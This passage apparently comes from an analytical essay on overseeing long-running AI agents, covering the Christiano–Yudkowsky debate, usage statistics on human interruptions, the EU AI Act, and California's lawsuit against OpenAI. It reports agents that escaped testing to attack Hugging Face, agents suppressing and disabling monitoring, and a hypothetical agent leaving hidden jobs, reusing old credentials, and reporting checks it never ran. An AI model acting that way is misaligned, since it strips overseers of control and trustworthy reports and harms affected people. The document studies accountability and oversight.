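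Christiano preferred an agent that predicts what its user would tell it to do. He described a way to convert a safe system that consults people into one that rarely does. When the original would ask a person, the new system asks only with a small probability and otherwise acts on the answer it predicts. He claimed that the new system could fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or the original would have failed too. He also doubted that a system could follow instructions safely if it couldn't make such predictions.

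Yudkowsky's reply began "Well, YES" and focused more on prediction than on the burden of human input. He thought he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is to predict people fully and correctly. A cautious system might be able to make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, which he considered plausibly much easier, though still not easy. If he is right, Christiano's alternative fails because the predictions aren't good enough, and somebody has to supply the human input, however burdensome that is.

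Later in the exchange Yudkowsky explained how small errors of prediction could add up. Imagine an important remark that a person would make in one out of every 100 rounds of instructions. A system that always predicts the likeliest response will predict that the person doesn't make the remark, and it will be right 99% of the time. But if the rounds are independent, the chance that a real person makes the remark at least once in 100 rounds is

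1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The predicted person never makes the remark, which is a serious omission if the remark is "this has gone far enough". Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that the remark becomes very likely after 99 rounds of silence, so leaving it out would be a plain error. Yudkowsky replied in advance that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds.

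Delegating whole tasks is a compromise between these positions. A person decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result, and the agent makes most decisions in between. If 2,000 human hours of work were divided into one-hour tasks, the person would have to decide whether to accept 2,000 results. With 40-hour tasks there would be 50, but each would cover 40 times as much work, so the reviewer could miss more. Christiano's objection is strongest against very small tasks, and Yudkowsky's worry applies most to very large ones, in which the agent spends a long time guessing what its principal would say.

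### How people oversee long runs

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, shows how this compromise was working in practice. Part of it covers Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and the rest covers individual tool calls by customers' agents.

| Measure | Newer users or simpler work | Experienced users or more complex work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions' experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
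| Claude Code turns the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Customers' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (minimal complexity) | 67% (high complexity) |

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. The researchers interpret this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. They advise against laws requiring people to approve every action, which they say would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The last row fits Christiano's prediction, since the researchers suggest that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages in that row are upper bounds because Claude, which did the classifying, sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

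The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. A turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it, so these times don't measure how long tasks take.

Judging by the reasons for stopping, people and agents seem to settle a good part of a task's boundary during the work. When Claude stopped of its own accord, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval. A more complete specification could have prevented some of these. But the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and users often can't make that choice until the agent has found out what the options are. When users interrupted, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction,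 and 5% were to change what they wanted.

In OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own researchers, more than half of the successful tasks from the preceding six months that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those hours are human working time, so the figure is not evidence about agents that run unattended for a working day.

It is also hard to tell why researchers intervened. They may have been correcting a mistake or adding a new request, and only a correction means they caught a deviation. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may well have been the ones with the vaguest completion criteria. The figure does show that, even among tasks that ended well, people at a leading AI company usually didn't just write a request and come back for the result.

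OpenAI's researchers may be finding it harder to keep watch over their agents, because more of them now run four or more at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making the oversight of agents one of three measurements that AI developers share with the public. Any such measurement will depend on the unit it uses, such as actions or tasks. If a person reviews one action in a task of 200, then 0.5% of actions have been reviewed, but 100% of tasks have had a human review.

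### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Many duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that puts the system on the market. An organisation that uses the system, such as the firm with the database, is a deployer.

An intended purpose is usually much broader than a task. A provider might describe its agent as software for office work, and a firm using it might ask it to move a database. The difference matters when the purpose determines which rules apply. Filtering job applications is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act makes an exception for systems intended to perform a "narrow procedural task". An agent that only converts CVs to a common format would probably qualify for this exception.

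If the firm tells the agent to start rejecting applicants who have no degree, the firm has probably changed the intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties. If the agent gradually starts doing this without being told to, while tidying the files, it's unclear whether anybody has changed the purpose in the Act's sense, even though the effect on applicants is the same.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use started and ended. A provider of any other high-risk system could therefore probably comply with a log that records every tool call but not which task it belonged to.

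The rules on human oversight require that a person can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This is demanding for an agent because what counts as a safe state can change from one stage of the task to the next, as it does during the migration's final switch. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

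None of these high-risk rules would normally apply to the migration, because moving a shop's database is not on the list. They may not apply to an AI company's internal tests either. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". Whether the exclusion covers a test whose agents escape onto the internet is disputed.

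A developer can argue that it was testing an unreleased model in a laboratory, and that an escape doesn't make this a real-world test because nobody intended one. But the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The developer's argument relies on the planned boundary of the test, but what the agents actually do affects the people whose servers they reach.

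### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't depend on the purpose of any one task. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sues the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

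The suit makes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which is interference with rights a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

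An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

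Bonta's theory does not require anyone at OpenAI to have asked for an attack. He objects to what the company itself chose to test, which safeguards it left out and what it told the public. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said at a press conference, as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. His theory counts against the third premise because, if it succeeds, a court could hold a company responsible for what 700 agents did without establishing each agent's exact instructions.

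Records would still help link the attack to OpenAI's agents and show what the company could have noticed. They may also affect the penalty, which depends on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once for each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents in the attack the same way would bring it to $3.5 million. A court might instead count misleading statements. Any of these sums would be small for OpenAI, so the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

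According to the complaint, as Boone reports it, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This bears on the second premise because a monitor is no use once the agent has disabled it, however exact the monitor's reference.

### Harm after the work is finished

In the California case, the agents were still running when they did the damage, but for the firm with the database, some of the harm comes after its agent has reported success and stopped. The agent has no money and can't be sued, so somebody else has to answer for the harm. The legal result depends on the contracts and the country, but it is reasonable to start by asking who could have prevented the harm.

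| Harm that appears later | Who could have prevented it | What the firm needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A leftover job overwrites staff's corrections | The firm, by asking what was still running; the harness's operator, by checking before it closed the task | Everything the agent started |
| All employees can read customers' payment details | Whoever wrote or approved a completion criterion that left out permissions | The criterion, and who approved it |
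| The agent uses its old password a month later | The firm, by closing the account; the harness's operator, by ending the run | Which accounts were used after the task closed |
| The agent reported checks that it had never run | The model's developer, by fixing or disclosing a known tendency; the firm, by comparing the report with the log | The tool calls, and any warnings the developer gave |

More than one party may be responsible for the same harm. Declaring a task finished does not remove responsibility for something that went wrong while the task was open. Leaving the job behind was a mistake at hour 40, even though the job overwrote nothing until later.

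Acceptance can still matter if the firm pays another company to run the agent. Under their contract, once the firm accepts the work, it might bear the cost of any faults it could have found by inspecting it. Those would include a missing table, but probably not a job hidden on a rented machine and absent from the agent's report.

The firm's customers are in a different position because they never agreed to the completion criterion. The fact that the migration passed all its checks may settle an argument between the firm and its supplier, but it doesn't help a customer whose payment details have been open to every employee. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people an agent affects from those who delegate to it or operate it, and argue that the affected people need their own channels for notice, objection and remedy.

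All of this depends on keeping records after the task ends. If the harness deletes its log when the task closes, the firm may be unable to tell whether the agent lost the permissions or an employee changed them the following week. Even six months can be too short, because some entries in the new database may go unread until the firm prepares its annual accounts. It would be sensible to keep the migration log at least until then.
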